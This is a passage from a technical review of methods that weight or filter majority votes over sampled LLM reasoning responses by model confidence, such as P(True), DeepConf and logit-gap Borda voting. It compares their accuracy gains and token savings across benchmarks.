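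The same results look much smaller as gains in accuracy. With ten responses, weighting votes by P(True) improved accuracy over the plain vote by 1.1% in relative terms, and weighting by response probability improved it by 0.8%. For a model at 75% accuracy, either gain is less than one percentage point. The savings are large because the accuracy of a plain vote rises slowly after the first few samples, so matching a small gain takes many more votes.

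Much of the benefit comes from breaking ties. When Taubenfeld and colleagues used P(True) only to break ties in votes over ten responses, they still saved 28% of the samples, well over half of what the full method saved.

P(True) seems to be lower when the reasoning has visible flaws. Taubenfeld and colleagues had two people check 90 responses for signs of poor reasoning, without knowing the scores or the correct answers. The responses came from cases where the weighted and plain votes disagreed. The reviewers found such signs in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. Typical signs were a missing calculation or a result that matched none of the options.

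A separate critic model takes more compute than P(True), because it has to read each response from the beginning. *VecCISC* (Petullo, George and colleagues, 2026) reduces that compute by having the critic score fewer responses. It groups 20 responses by final answer, clusters the embeddings of the reasoning within each group, and sends the critic only the response nearest the centre of each cluster. Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, this cut the critic's tokens by 36% or 32%, depending on the clustering method, and accuracy mostly matched or exceeded that of scoring every response.

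They report a 47% saving for the whole procedure, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The critic accounts for 77% of all tokens, and the method does not shorten the original responses, so cutting the critic's tokens by 36% should save about 28% overall.

### Filtering before the vote

DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, discards the least confident candidates and then holds a weighted vote among the rest. Its scores start from the top-20 version of self-certainty at each token, and the main ones differ in which tokens they average:

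- **Whole response:** the average over every token.
- **Tail:** the average over the last 2,048 tokens.
- **Lowest window:** the lowest average over any 2,048 consecutive tokens.
- **Bottom 10%:** the average of the lowest tenth of such windows.

The selector keeps either the top 10% or the top 90% of candidates by confidence. Filtering can change which answer wins the vote when mild confidence weights would not. Suppose 150 of 512 candidates are correct and 250 share one wrong answer. If 20% of the correct candidates and 8% of those wrong ones pass the filter, the correct answer wins by 30 votes to 20. If the wrong candidates pass at a higher rate than the correct ones, filtering increases the wrong answer's relative lead.

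Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 responses to each problem and averaged results over 64 random draws of 512 of these responses. They tested five open-weight models on four mathematics contests, and three of the models on GPQA-Diamond as well. The table shows some of the results in per cent, including large gains and large losses. DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3-8B model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1.

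| Model and contest | Plain vote | Weighted vote, all kept | Top 10% by whole response | Top 10% by tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 84.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 88.9 |
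| Average of all 23 combinations | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.5 |

Weighting votes by confidence without filtering changed almost nothing, as with Kang and colleagues' sum. Keeping only the most confident 10% of responses raised the average by 0.9 to 1.5 points, but individual results rose by as much as 15 points or fell by as much as 13, which is about four of the 30 problems in each contest. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to models being confident in wrong answers. Keeping the top 90% was safer but gained only a few tenths of a point. Filtering by confidence in the first tenth of each response lowered the average to 81.9%.

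Zhou and colleagues tested DeepConf on AIME and GPQA-Diamond with 256 responses instead of 512, using three of the same models and two Gemma models. They found smaller gains. A plain vote scored 78.71%. Keeping only the top 10% of responses raised this to 79.29% when they were ranked by the tail score, but lowered it to 77.51% when they were ranked by the bottom-10% score.

A trained scorer can use more of the information in these confidence values. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network to predict whether a response is correct from the confidence values of its last 2,048 tokens, without using its text. Weighting votes by this prediction beat both a plain vote and a vote weighted by tail confidence. Training used 600 questions with known answers for each benchmark, so this method lacks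 the main convenience of untrained selectors, which is that they need no training data.

#### Stopping weak responses early

DeepConf can also save tokens while the model is still generating. It first completes 16 responses and uses their lowest-window scores to set a threshold. It then stops any later response as soon as a window's score falls below that threshold. It stops drawing new responses once one answer holds 95% of the total weight or it reaches the limit of 512 responses.

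With the strict threshold, which aims to keep the top 10%, this method used 44% to 85% fewer tokens on the contests than a plain vote over 512 responses. For the three models in the results table, accuracy ranged from 0.9 points below the plain vote to 7.8 points above it. With the loose threshold, the method used 19% to 59% fewer tokens, and accuracy changed little in most cases.

Confidence accounts for only part of the saving. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, cutting off low-confidence responses saved 30% of the tokens. Stopping once the answers agreed raised the total saving to 67%, but a plain vote could use a similar stopping rule.

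### Late confidence for weights, early confidence for sample size

Zhou and colleagues use confidence late in a response to weight votes, because it carries more information than early confidence about which response is correct. They use early confidence to decide how many responses to draw, since it mostly reflects how hard the question is.

The method ranks candidates by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens. The lowest-ranked gets one vote, the next gets two, and so on, which is Borda voting with $p = 1$ and the logit gap as the score. It was compared with other selectors on the same 256 responses per question, with accuracy averaged over five models and three benchmarks. Picking the response with the highest top-20 self-certainty gave 73.85% accuracy, well below the plain vote at 78.71%. Borda voting with the same self-certainty score and $p = 1.2$ gave 79.63%, so a score that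 does badly on its own can still improve a vote slightly. Voting with the logit gap gave 79.71%.

The benefit depends on the model. The table compares each model's gain with how well the logit gap over the last 1,000 tokens separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

| Model | Discrimination | Plain vote | Late-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.683 | 75.43 | 76.45 |
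| Qwen3-32B | 0.652 | 79.63 | 81.31 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.675 | 62.11 | 64.38 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.533 | 91.39 | 91.49 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.584 | 84.98 | 84.94 |

The three models with higher discrimination gained one to two points, and the other two gained almost nothing. Those two were also the most accurate to begin with, so they had less room to improve. The average gain was 2.2 points on AIME 2024 and 0.4 on each of the other benchmarks, which is less than one extra correct answer per model on each benchmark.

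Zhou and colleagues decide how many responses to sample by counting those whose average logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens reaches a threshold. They fixed one threshold per model using a separate contest. Sampling stops when 32 responses have reached the threshold or 256 have been drawn, and all the responses vote, including those below the threshold. Hard questions tend to produce fewer responses that reach the threshold, so they get more samples.

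| Method | Accuracy | Tokens relative to 256 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, 32 responses | 78.27 | 0.125 |
| Plain vote, early allocation | 78.44 | 0.176 |
| Late-weighted vote, early allocation | 79.54 | 0.176 |
| Plain vote, 128 responses | 78.63 | 0.500 |
| Plain vote, 256 responses | 78.71 | 1.000 |
| Late-weighted vote, 256 responses | 79.71 | 1.000 |

The combined method used 82% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 256 responses and was 0.8 points more accurate. Most of that reduction comes from drawing fewer responses, and little of it comes from confidence. A plain vote over a fixed 32 responses uses 88% fewer tokens than the 256-response vote and is only 0.4 points less accurate. Early allocation adds 0.17 points to the 32-response vote but uses 41% more tokens. Confidence helps most clearly in late weighting, which adds 1.1 points without using more tokens. Zhou and colleagues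 did not report late weighting with a fixed 32 responses, which might be nearly as accurate as the combined method with fewer tokens.

### When answers do not match

All these methods add up weights for each answer, so, like a plain vote, they need answers that can be matched automatically. When the model writes code, the formulas could treat a cluster of programs with identical outputs as one answer, but none of these weighted-vote studies tested this.

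Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, look for agreement in the model's internal activations instead. Their method records which neurons contribute strongly to each response and picks the response whose set of neurons overlaps most with those of its nearest neighbours. With 64 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, it scored 85.0% on AIME problems, close to the plain vote's 86.7%. On code, it raised accuracy on HumanEval from 96.0% for an average response to 98.2%, but made almost no difference on LiveCodeBench (61.9% and 61.7%). With an 8-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy on HumanEval from 92.1% to 89.6%. The method needs access to the activations, so it can't be used with commercial services.
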